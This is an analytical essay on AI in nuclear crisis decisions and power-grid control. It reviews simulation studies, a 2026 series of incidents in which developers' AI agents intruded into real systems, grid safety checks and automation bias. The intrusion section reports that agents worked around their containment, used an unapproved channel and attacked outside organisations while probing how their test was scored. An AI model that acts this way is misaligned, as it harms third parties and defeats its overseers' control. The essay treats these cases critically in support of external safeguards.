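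Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent or a score, using multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers put every prompt to every model five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the escalation scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

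Researchers tested GPT-5.2 in all three studies. It launched in every English run of Touchent's one-sided game, reached the tactical level in every one of Payne's deadline games, and almost never recommended nuclear use in the multiple-choice questions. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from what the researchers asked it to do. A government therefore can't use any of these percentages to estimate how often the model would recommend a strike in a real crisis.

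The multiple-choice format also distorts the results by leaving out options such as private talks or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all the topics in the benchmark, most of the alternatives the models then proposed resembled one of the original options with conditions attached, so the missing choices probably do not overturn the main result.

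### Unstable advice

The simulations are better evidence of how consistent a model's advice is than of its average tendency to recommend nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt five times and found that all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of escalation prompts, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A commander who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

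Touchent also found that language affected the launch rate. In the version where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. In a further experiment, he told the model which language to write its analysis in. With the same English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it had to analyse in English and in 37% when it had to analyse in Japanese. The instruction to analyse in English more than doubled the original launch rate, although it added no facts about the crisis. Five of the other models launched in most runs in every language, so changing the language is not a general remedy.

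Some variation in a model's advice to different countries is reasonable. When the models advised North Korea, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. A consistent model also isn't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

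None of the three studies shows that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Payne's models used them earlier and more often than humans in the same scenarios, but no humans played his game. Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He acknowledges that this record may make people look more restrained than they are, because few crises have put them under enough pressure. Human players also know they are playing a game, so the fair comparison would be with people who played under the same rules.

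*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) came closer to such a test by comparing models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their choices when the scenario changed. However, the game had no nuclear options, and the models are now old.

None of the three newer studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, or other models of that generation. Results from one model are a poor guide to how another will behave. In a version of Touchent's game where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company and generation, never launched. The newest models could be more or less restrained than the ones Payne tested, and finding out would require rerunning his tournament with them.

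### Agents in real systems

The 2026 intrusions avoid the main weakness of the simulations because the agents acted on real computers. The best-documented intrusion was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 8 and 13 July, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the platform and ran code on 41 of the live server processes that handle its datasets, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report. OpenAI has since conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response.

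Nobody had ordered the attack. METR, a research nonprofit, published its own investigation in August and judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. It counted about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. In the earlier example of ten utilities using one model, the systems failed together because they shared a flaw, whereas these agents also influenced one another. However, about 500 of them did not join the attack, and agents at separate utilities would normally have no channel between them.

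Another OpenAI agent reached Australia's Medicare statistics service, where it read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, confirmed this at the United Nations. It also reports that OpenAI told Australian authorities on 10 September, three months after detecting the access. OpenAI later said it had notified more than 100 organisations its agents might have affected. Some agents had altered outside websites, and Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) reports that one changed a third party's database.

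Other developers had similar incidents, though on the available accounts theirs began with a mistake in setting up a test:

- **Anthropic** disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in tests going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
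- **Google** disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The test was connected to the internet by mistake, and its fictional target shared a domain name with a real company.
- **Meta** confirmed in August that one of its models had changed another company's internal systems. An outside testing firm had accidentally given the model internet access.

In the newest official disclosure, India's cyber response team, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that AI agents under research and testing had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports that none of the victims had noticed and that the developers reported the intrusions themselves. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that the agents read business records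 that included personal and confidential material. CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims, so some of these cases may be ones that OpenAI and others had already disclosed.

These delays matter when a human is on the loop, because a person can stop only what they notice. In the Indian cases the organisations did not notice the intrusions, and in the Australian case months passed before the government heard about it. Control room staff watch their equipment more closely than most organisations watch their databases, but they would still need to distinguish an agent's unauthorised action from its normal work.

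### The Astra simulation

Unlike a list of incidents, a controlled test can show how often such behaviour occurs. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack reaches its targets through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed one in 6.3% of runs. Nobody had asked the model to attack, and the targets were outside its assigned task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

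The Institute tested Astra in a fully simulated environment without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which filter dangerous cyber activity, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the released product would attack anyone. It does suggest that the model's own restraint is unreliable without those filters. The rise from 6.3% is harder to interpret, because a count of completed attacks does not show whether Astra attempts them more often or fails less often. Either would be bad news for an owner deciding how much access to grant.

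OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Cyber were more reassuring, because the model almost always left an out-of-scope service alone. Both results can be right, since the models and the tests differ. But if a utility had seen only one of them, its view of how well an agent stays within its assignment would depend heavily on which one.

### What the intrusions mean for grids and weapons

Supporters of faster adoption can fairly object that nearly all of these cases arose during training or testing. In a cybersecurity test, developers ask an agent to break into a target. If that target shares its name with a real company and the test is accidentally connected to the internet, an agent that attacks the company may have mistaken it for the target. Google's case looks much like this. A utility would not instruct its agent to attack anything.

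The objection is weaker for the Hugging Face case, where the agents actively worked around the restrictions meant to contain them. The task was also fairly ordinary in one respect, since the agents were trying to do well at what their developers had assigned. An agent assigned to keep a network's costs down could also find a restriction in its way. It is unknown whether it would respond like the agents in the test, and the Hugging Face case is a reason to find out before connecting it to the equipment.

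Nobody outside the companies knows how many times these agents ran without incident, which is a larger gap in the evidence. More than 100 affected organisations is a lot for a few thousand runs but not for many millions. The count may also be too low, because most known cases came to light when a developer reviewed its own records. It would be a mistake to use these incidents to estimate a yearly probability of disaster (the Δp in the break-even formula).

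The reported damage from these incidents consists of exposed data, altered websites and databases, and unauthorised code on servers. No agent in the disclosed cases operated a utility's breakers or pumps, and no case involved a weapon. People who deliberately direct AI at targets have affected more organisations in a single campaign. According to Eurasia Review, the security firm GreyNoise found 395 organisations in 48 countries with compromised print-management software after an AI-assisted campaign in September. That supports giving defenders capable tools at least as much as it supports restricting access to those tools.

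The intrusions weaken one assumption behind access restriction, that the connections an owner has ruled out are absent. Google, Meta and Anthropic, or the firms that tested for them, wrongly believed that their models were in closed environments. These are specialists, and a small water utility is likely to make such mistakes more often. OpenAI did have restrictions in place, but hundreds of agents searching for a way around them found one. An owner who relies on limited access therefore has to test the barrier, including against an agent as capable as the one it contains.

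## How much of a power grid can an AI system run?

Keeping an agent out of the control room also means losing any useful work it could do there. The size of that loss depends on which part of the grid it would control, because the parts run at very different speeds. The wires store almost no energy, so power plants have to match their output to customers' use at every moment. The frequency of the current shows how closely supply matches demand. It should stay close to 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe, and it falls when demand exceeds supply.

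### Control from milliseconds to days

| Layer | Typical speed | Task | Could a person stop a wrong action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds | Disconnect a faulty line or machine. | No. |
| Automatic frequency correction | Seconds | Raise or cut output to match demand. | Only after its effects appear. |
| Dispatch | About every five minutes | Set the output of each plant. | Often, if someone notices quickly. |
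| Day-ahead scheduling | Hours | Decide which plants will run tomorrow. | Yes, until it is too late to start a slow plant. |

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line. When a tree touches the line, the relay opens a circuit breaker, usually within a tenth of a second. Disconnecting a healthy line moves its load to neighbouring lines, while leaving a faulty line connected can cause equipment to burn out or start a fire. These narrow devices already make this decision well, so AI is more likely to be used to adjust their settings as grid conditions change.

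*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), places autonomous control of this kind in its highest category of consequence. False measurements could lead such a system to split the grid or reconnect a line at the wrong moment. Nobody can stop a wrong disconnection in time, but an engineer can check a new setting before the relay receives it. Without that check, a bad setting might go unnoticed for months, until the next fault.

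When a large power plant fails, the grid's frequency immediately starts to fall. Other plants automatically raise their output within seconds, and a central controller then sends them new targets every few seconds. Researchers have studied using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to run this controller and batteries. A controller that overcorrects can make the frequency swing further each time. If the frequency falls too far, relays cut off whole districts to save the rest of the grid. Stewart and colleagues also list the risk that AI systems destabilise the frequency by all responding the same way at once.

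Delay is a problem at this speed even without a person involved. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a battery that should respond within one second but whose data take five seconds to arrive. A large general-purpose model in a distant data centre is a poor fit for this task, and engineers might have to run a smaller model next to the battery instead. Some slower responses are still useful. Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management* describes a trial in which a data centre cut its power use by 30% in roughly 30 seconds during a simulated emergency.

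About every five minutes, a dispatch program recalculates how much power each plant should produce to find the cheapest combination that keeps every line within its limits. Neural networks can approximate this calculation much faster than conventional software, and AI can also improve the forecasts that go into it. One study that Stewart and colleagues cite found up to 30% fewer grid imbalances when machine-learning forecasts were combined with live sensor data. A wrong dispatch order can overload a line, but an overhead line usually takes minutes to overheat and sag, so an operator who notices can often reverse the order.

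Scheduling leaves people the most time to check an AI system's work. Operators decide the day before which plants to start, because a large steam plant can need many hours to warm up. AI already helps them forecast demand, wind and sunshine. California's grid operator is also piloting an assistant that reads reports of equipment outages and summarises what they mean for the grid. A bad forecast can leave too few plants running on a cold evening. People have hours to catch the mistake, but they need some reason to doubt the forecast.

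A frontier model therefore fits best in dispatch and scheduling, where there is time to check its answer before it takes effect. The check should test more than line limits, because an action can bring every line within its limits and still leave the grid in danger.

### The N-1 rule and one overloaded line

The central safety rule in grid operation is called N-1. A grid with N components in service has to keep working after the sudden loss of any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. Operators can break this rule without seeing anything wrong on their screens, because it concerns a failure that hasn't happened yet.

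In this invented example, three lines bring 630 megawatts (MW) to a city. One line is direct, and the other two take long detours. Operators cannot simply choose how much each line carries, because power divides among parallel routes according to their electrical properties. Here the direct line carries 420 MW, four times the 105 MW on each detour.

The direct line can carry 400 MW indefinitely and 520 MW for half an hour. It is now carrying 420 MW, 20 MW over its long-term limit. An AI system proposes opening the breakers on the direct line. The two detours would then carry 315 MW each, within their 350 MW limits. The overload would disappear immediately, no power plant would have to change its output, and the action would cost almost nothing.

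Before the proposal is carried out, a separate conventional program calculates the power flow that would result, then repeats the calculation with each remaining line removed in turn. If either detour failed, the other would have to carry all 630 MW, 80% more than its limit. Its protective equipment would disconnect it and the city would lose its entire outside supply, so the program rejects the proposal.

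| Option | Direct line now | Each detour now | Highest load after losing one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 420 MW | 105 MW | 504 MW on the direct line, which can carry 520 MW for half an hour |
| Open the direct line, as the AI system proposes | 0 MW | 315 MW | 630 MW on a detour that can carry 350 MW |
| Raise the output of a plant inside the city by 60 MW | 380 MW | 95 MW | 456 MW on the direct line, which can carry 520 MW for half an hour |

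The proposal would have made the city less safe than the overload did. With the direct line still in service, operators would have half an hour to act after losing any one line. Raising the output of the city's own plant removes the overload and keeps that half hour, but the extra fuel costs money.

Because of this difference in cost, an AI system might learn to prefer the wrong action. If its developers reward it for clearing overloads cheaply, opening the line earns a higher reward in every training case where no second line fails, and second failures are rare. A hurried operator might also approve the proposal, because the alarm would clear and every remaining line would be within its limit.

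### Enforcing limits outside the model

An engineer could write the N-1 rule into the AI system's instructions. Like the earlier instruction only to read, this works only if the system obeys it, and the system must also calculate correctly. Neither is necessary if a separate program controls the only route to the breakers. The AI system sends that program a request, and the program carries out the action only if it calculates that the action satisfies the rule.

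Stewart and colleagues describe arrangements of this kind, in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. The main advantage is that engineers can show that the check, a much simpler program, calculates power flows correctly and that nothing can bypass it, instead of having to prove how the neural network will behave in every situation. This is still hard, but power companies have long experience with such calculations.

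Checking takes computing time because a large grid has thousands of components that could fail. AI may speed this up. An official at Argonne National Laboratory said in November 2026 that a new AI model of the grid had done calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk. Those were demonstrations, and a fast model may still be inaccurate in unusual conditions. Such a model could search through many possible actions and pass the best few to the conventional program. If the AI model also made the final check, that would bring back the problem the separate program was meant to solve.

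A separate check can still fail if it relies on the same wrong data. Stewart and colleagues point out that a zero in a utility's data may mean that a sensor is offline. If one of the detours in the example were already out of service but the data showed it as connected, the program could approve an action that blacked out the city. An attacker could cause the same blackout deliberately by falsifying the measurements. The check therefore needs some measurements that the AI system doesn't use, and a way to detect readings that contradict each other.

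A power-flow calculation tests only what its designers included. It can show that switching on a line is safe for the grid, but not whether a repair crew is touching the line. Utilities rely on people to verify the locks and tags that protect those crews, and an AI system shouldn't be able to override these safeguards.

The N-1 rule also does not cover common-mode failures, because it considers the loss of only one component at a time. It would make sense to count a model shared by several control rooms as one component and test whether the grid could survive every copy failing at once. Operators could run that test with existing methods, although a model that sends wrong orders is harder to simulate than one that stops working.

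### Where AI would help most

The case for giving AI more authority depends on how much it would gain, and the best results in RAND's research come from outside the control room. van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, used a computer model of the power system to compare several applications. RAND gives the results for one bitterly cold week in Europe, when the grid struggled to keep homes warm:

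- AI that adjusted the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.
- AI that moved electricity use to cheaper hours had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp changes in demand.
- AI that controlled wind-farm turbines produced almost no savings.

These results come from a model of one difficult week, so the 10% saving should not be extrapolated to a full year. They do show that AI can help a grid considerably without being able to open a transmission breaker. A mistake in one building's heating affects only that building, but the same error across thousands of buildings could shift demand enough to affect the grid.

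The study provides weaker evidence against AI in grid operations. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that applications on the grid's side of the meter were effective, but they acknowledge that their method may have missed the benefits. They also found combining applications doesn't necessarily improve every aspect of energy security.

Local networks are a more favourable example. Stewart and colleagues report that Entergy Louisiana uses AI with smart meter data to predict transformer failures, reroute power and isolate problems automatically. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. Prevented outages are difficult to verify, but the system is in use and acts by itself. A mistake on a local network also usually affects far fewer people than one on the transmission grid.

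Stewart and colleagues also rate the consequences of going without AI. The table compares their ratings for three uses.

| Use | If an attack or fault corrupts the AI system | If the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on the network | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, of how bad an outcome would be, and they don't estimate how likely it is. They still support treating these uses differently. Slow fault-finding can prolong outages and leave a fallen line sparking in dry grass, so a utility that refuses AI for this task also accepts a safety risk. For autonomous control, a corrupted system could do more harm than going without one would.

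### When many operators adopt AI

RAND has also studied how AI adoption by many companies could affect a whole grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, models the grid as a game between electricity generators and aggregators, which buy electricity for groups of customers. Each player tries to increase its own payoff, but all players lose when supply and demand don't match.

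On each turn, one player may change how much it produces or consumes. The probability that it chooses a particular action a is

p(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′)),

where u(a) is the player's payoff from that action and the sum covers every action a′ it could choose. A higher T makes the player more likely to choose the best action. Worse actions become less likely, but their probability never reaches zero.

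In the most important experiment, players with AI could choose from the full range of actions, while players without it could choose only actions close to what they were already doing. No actual AI system took part, so the experiment measured the effect of having more options.

Having more options can be dangerous. Suppose a player has one good action and 200 very bad ones, each of which scores 10 lower than the good one after multiplying by T. The player has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of choosing any particular bad action, but a 0.9% chance of choosing one of the 200 on each turn. If every player had these options, a game of 1,000 turns would contain about nine serious mistakes. A player restricted to small changes can also choose badly, but the other players can more easily make up for it.

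Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns at each level of adoption, from one AI-enabled generator and one AI-enabled aggregator up to twelve of each. When only a few players had AI, the grid's overall performance rose to its best level and largely stayed there. With more AI-enabled players, performance rose faster, but more simulations later fell to a much worse level. In the baseline simulations, where every player had the full range of actions, no simulation that settled at that worse level recovered.

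RAND's public summary of the work suggests that operators without AI struggled to understand unexpected moves by operators who had it. The model doesn't represent understanding. After a large mistake, the next player might be the wrong type to correct it, or might be unable to change its output or demand enough.

Restricting AI-enabled players to small changes removed the instability, but performance settled about 65 times as far below the ideal as it did with only a few unrestricted AI-enabled players. The worst level was nearly five times further below the ideal than that. In this model, restriction protects against the worst outcome by giving up some of the best ones, a tradeoff much like the fuel cost in the N-1 example.

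Performance did not decline in the same way when Tapia and colleagues gave players other advantages, such as more frequent turns, fewer communication failures or a higher chance of choosing the best action. But they changed only one advantage at a time, so the simulations don't show whether an AI system with both a wide range of actions and a very low error rate would avoid the problem, as a supporter of faster adoption would expect better models to do.

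The game has no transmission lines that can overload, so it can't produce a cascading blackout. Tapia and colleagues also couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. Their work is a reason to watch for problems as adoption spreads, even after a successful trial at one utility, but regulators can't use it to determine how many utilities would be too many.

### Bounded authority

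Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), researchers at Australia's national science agency, reach a similar recommendation in *SoK*, a review of a much wider literature. They screened 250 records on AI, security and critical infrastructure and kept 226. They conclude that AI authority over high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions should be limited, observable and reversible, with people able to take over, an approach they call bounded deployment.

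In one of their scenarios, a grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals and incident reports. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure. An operator under time pressure accepts it. The program in the N-1 example could block the action if it would cause a dangerous power flow. It would protect less well against an altered manual that led someone to change a relay's settings, unless engineers had built a separate check for those settings.

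Limited authority could mean that the assistant can read data but not send commands, or that it can act only through a program that allows a short list of actions. Observability requires records and alarms that people can use in time to act. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of unsafe behavior until someone or something has contained it, including the time to interpret an alert and get approval. If an alarm takes 10 seconds, an operator needs a minute to confirm it, and approval and action take another three minutes, the total is just over four minutes, which is fast enough for the overloaded line in the example but far too slow for a falling frequency.

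Reversibility is harder to judge on a grid than in an office. An operator can usually close a breaker again in seconds, but by then other lines may have disconnected or a patient's home ventilator may have lost power. A utility should therefore ask whether it could undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

Parts of this approach are well established. Control rooms already simulate the loss of components, and computer systems routinely limit what each account may do. But Thapa and colleagues do not test the complete arrangement with a frontier model on a working grid. They say further research is needed on bounded deployment and on monitors that would stop an AI system when it left its operating envelope. The recommendation is plausible because its components address known weaknesses, but no one has yet measured a reduction in outages.

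The evidence is also uneven. Thapa and colleagues found 157 sources relevant to new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 on how AI failures might spread between infrastructure systems. They warn that these counts reflect how much researchers have published, not how often incidents occur. The shortage still matters because cascading failure is one of the main reasons for restricting AI on a grid, and it is the area with the least evidence on whether the restrictions are too strict or too weak.

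### Returning to manual control

Every limit on an AI system needs a plan for what happens when the system stops. Stewart and colleagues recommend a manual override on every system. They also recommend that control return automatically to human operators or conservative, rule-based software when the AI system's output leaves its expected bounds or its confidence is low. Some utilities also use watchdog programs that monitor whether the input data are intact and how long the system takes to respond. These programs can detect a slow or broken system more easily than one that gives wrong answers promptly and confidently.

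The fallback has to suit the speed of the task. People can take over day-ahead scheduling, and they can handle some dispatch decisions if they accept higher costs and larger safety margins. They can't correct the frequency of a large grid every few seconds, so the fallback for that task has to be conventional software that is already running and ready to take control.

A car that detects a fault can often pull over, but a grid has no equally safe way to stop. Disconnecting customers endangers people who depend on electricity, while keeping a damaged line connected can start a wildfire. California utilities have cut power in high winds because they judged fire the greater danger. In Utah, operators cut power to more than 800 homes after a woman climbed onto a live transformer. A fallback rule that always kept the power on, or always cut it, would have been wrong in some of these situations.

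Human operators may also become worse at taking over. Stewart and colleagues warn that when AI does the work for years, operators can lose the skills and awareness of the system they need. An operator who once handled 500 difficult switching decisions a year might handle five after automation. Those five would probably be harder than average, because the AI system would hand over cases where it had failed or was unsure. New employees would be even less prepared because they would never have had the earlier practice.

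This problem makes years of smooth operation harder to interpret. They may show that the AI system is reliable, but meanwhile the utility becomes less able to cope without it. Some dependence may be unavoidable. Stewart and colleagues expect grids to become too complex for people to manage in real time without AI, partly because data centres' electricity use doesn't follow the weather or time of day as traditional demand does.

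Utilities can slow operators' loss of skill by having them run parts of the grid without AI on scheduled days and practise rare emergencies in a simulator. Thapa and colleagues also recommend exercises in which staff work with degraded systems. These should include a case where the AI system appears to work but gives wrong advice, because manual skill is useful only if staff recognise that they need to take over.

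Paying for practice and spare staff reduces the benefit of automation in the break-even formula. In the earlier example, letting the system act alone added $5 million a year. If keeping a trained crew costs $4 million a year, the benefit falls to $1 million, and the acceptable increase in yearly disaster risk falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000.

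## What does human approval guarantee in nuclear command?

Power companies can train their operators to take over from an AI system. But US presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises and might have less than 10 minutes to decide on a launch, according to War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The decision also comes partway through a longer process, so how much a human's approval guarantees depends on what AI does before and after it.

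### From warning to launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the US process through an imagined Russian attack. Infrared satellites would probably detect the launches first, and ground radars would then look for the missiles. The United States requires warnings from independent kinds of sensor because a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. Officers discuss the evidence in a series of scripted conferences, and the president joins if the warning holds up. An aide who stays near the president carries the war plans, and Strategic Command can also adapt options to the crisis. The president chooses an option and proves their identity with codes from a card.

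The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes, and no one can complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also have an electronic lock that opens only with an authorised code.

| Step | What AI could add | How it could shape the outcome while a person still decides |
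|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Rule out false tracks and recognise faulty sensors. | It discards a real missile, and no officer sees the track. |
| Assessing the warning | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. | It turns several doubtful signals into one confident conclusion. |
| Advising the president | Prepare more options in less time. | It leaves out an option the president would have preferred. |
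| Deciding | Answer the president's questions. | The president has only the system's own information to check its answers against. |
| Sending the order | Route messages around jamming and detect forgeries. | It delays a genuine order, including an order to stop. |
| Carrying out the order | Monitor the weapons and help verify the order. | It removes delays that give people time to notice a mistake. |

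The case for AI is strongest at the start of this process. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor is producing strange readings. These tasks are useful because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. An officer can still check the original data if the system keeps it.

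Assessment is harder because someone has to decide how much weight to give each source. The Pentagon is adding large numbers of cheaper satellites that have not passed the strict certification required for nuclear warning, and Hays asks how much their data should count. A model that merges all the data has to assign a weight to each source, so commanders could end up relying on a weighting that none of them had considered.

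The value of human approval also depends on which options the person is shown. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that lacks the more creative solutions people might find. The president could reject them all, but would have only minutes to think of something else.

After the president orders a launch, crews verify that the order is authentic, but nobody asks them to judge whether the attack that prompted it is real. If a false warning convinced the president to give the order, every later check could work perfectly and the missiles would still launch. Land-based missiles cannot be recalled or disabled in flight.

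Some of this AI is already in use. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. This testimony goes further than the evidence Shanahan had six months earlier, but it doesn't show whether AI handles missile warnings.

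### The alarms of 1960 and 1983

The Russian outlet RTVI recounts two false alarms described in an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. On 5 October 1960, a new radar station in Greenland warned the North American air defence command, NORAD, of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the Moon, which was rising over Norway.

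Accounts differ on who resolved the alarm and how dangerous it was. In Orlando's version, the radar station corrected the mistake before NORAD had informed the president. In another well-known version, a NORAD officer resolved it by asking where the Soviet leader was and learning that he was in New York. Orlando says the error brought the world to the brink of nuclear war, but if the president never heard of it, several steps remained before a launch. It is also unclear what the 99.9% measured. If it was the certainty that the radar was receiving real signals, the figure was correct even though the alarm was false.

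On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more. Orlando writes that procedure required Petrov to report the attack but he did nothing, and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported it.

Both claims are disputed. Petrov later said he had told his superiors it was a false alarm. Russian officials have said a launch would have required confirmation from other sources, such as ground radars, so no single officer could have started or prevented a war. By their account, Petrov still did something valuable by stopping a dangerous report from going up the chain of command in a very tense year.

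In both cases people used information that didn't come from the sensors, a leader's whereabouts in one and the likely size of a first strike in the other. A modern language model could probably also point out that five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war. But Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong, since an enemy might fire a few missiles first to destroy radars or command posts. Historians know about these cases because they ended well, so they show that people can catch a machine's mistake but not how often they would.

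### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in a million, and the detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. About 99 of every 100 alarms would then be false.

Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore about 1%. More precisely, if p is the daily chance of attack, d the share of attacks detected and f the daily rate of false alarms, then

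P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Catching every attack instead of 99% would hardly change the probability that an alarm is real. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that probability to about 9%, a large improvement, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

| Warning system | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| One detector, with a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
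| One detector, with a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000 | 9% |
| Two of the first detectors that must agree, with unrelated false alarms | 99% |
| The same two, but 1% of each one's false alarms come from a shared cause | 49% |
| The first detector alone, in a crisis where the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

Requiring alarms from two kinds of sensor helps much more than making one of them ten times better. But common-mode failures can undo most of the benefit. If just 1% of false alarms have a common cause, an alarm from both sensors is about as informative as a coin toss. An AI system that combines the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them could introduce such a cause. Designers could avoid this by using AI to improve each sensor separately and showing the officers both results.

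A president could also misread a warning system's "99%" as a 99% chance of an attack, when it might mean that the system detects 99% of attacks. Training can introduce the same confusion. Developers have no real nuclear attacks to train the system on, so they would have to simulate them. If half of the simulated days contained attacks and nobody corrected for this, a system with the first detector's error rates would report a 99.99% chance of attack when the true chance was 1%.

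Sensors cannot measure the true chance of attack, so someone has to estimate it from politics, intelligence and what the other side has said. In a severe crisis it might be 1 in 1,000 a day, and the same alarm would then be right about 91% of the time. People can get the estimate badly wrong, especially when frightened, and jamming or unusual military activity may cause more false alarms in a crisis. A useful AI system would therefore report how its conclusion changes with the assumed chance of attack, instead of giving one number.

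### Automation bias

Better warning systems can make automation bias worse. People showing this bias may follow a machine's wrong recommendation, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people stop checking an aid that is almost never wrong.

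This effect could cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and a president would believe 1 in 100 of those alarms. The daily chance that the president believes a false alarm is then 1 in a million. Now suppose AI cuts false alarms tenfold, but the president trusts the improved system so much that they would believe 1 in 5. The daily chance doubles to 1 in 500,000. The improvement would still lower the chance if the share of false alarms the president believed rose less than tenfold, but nobody has measured how much a president's trust would grow.

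In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a target identification task. Each cadet identified the target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, and they were less prone to distorted judgments.

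This suggests that training can reduce automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey. A cadet with 12 minutes for a questionnaire and no lives at risk is also in a very different position from a president who has just heard that missiles are coming. The president hasn't spent years at a military academy learning about such systems.

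People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. So letting people overrule a machine doesn't always make a disaster less likely. They also need to be able to tell when the machine is wrong, which requires separate evidence and time to examine it.

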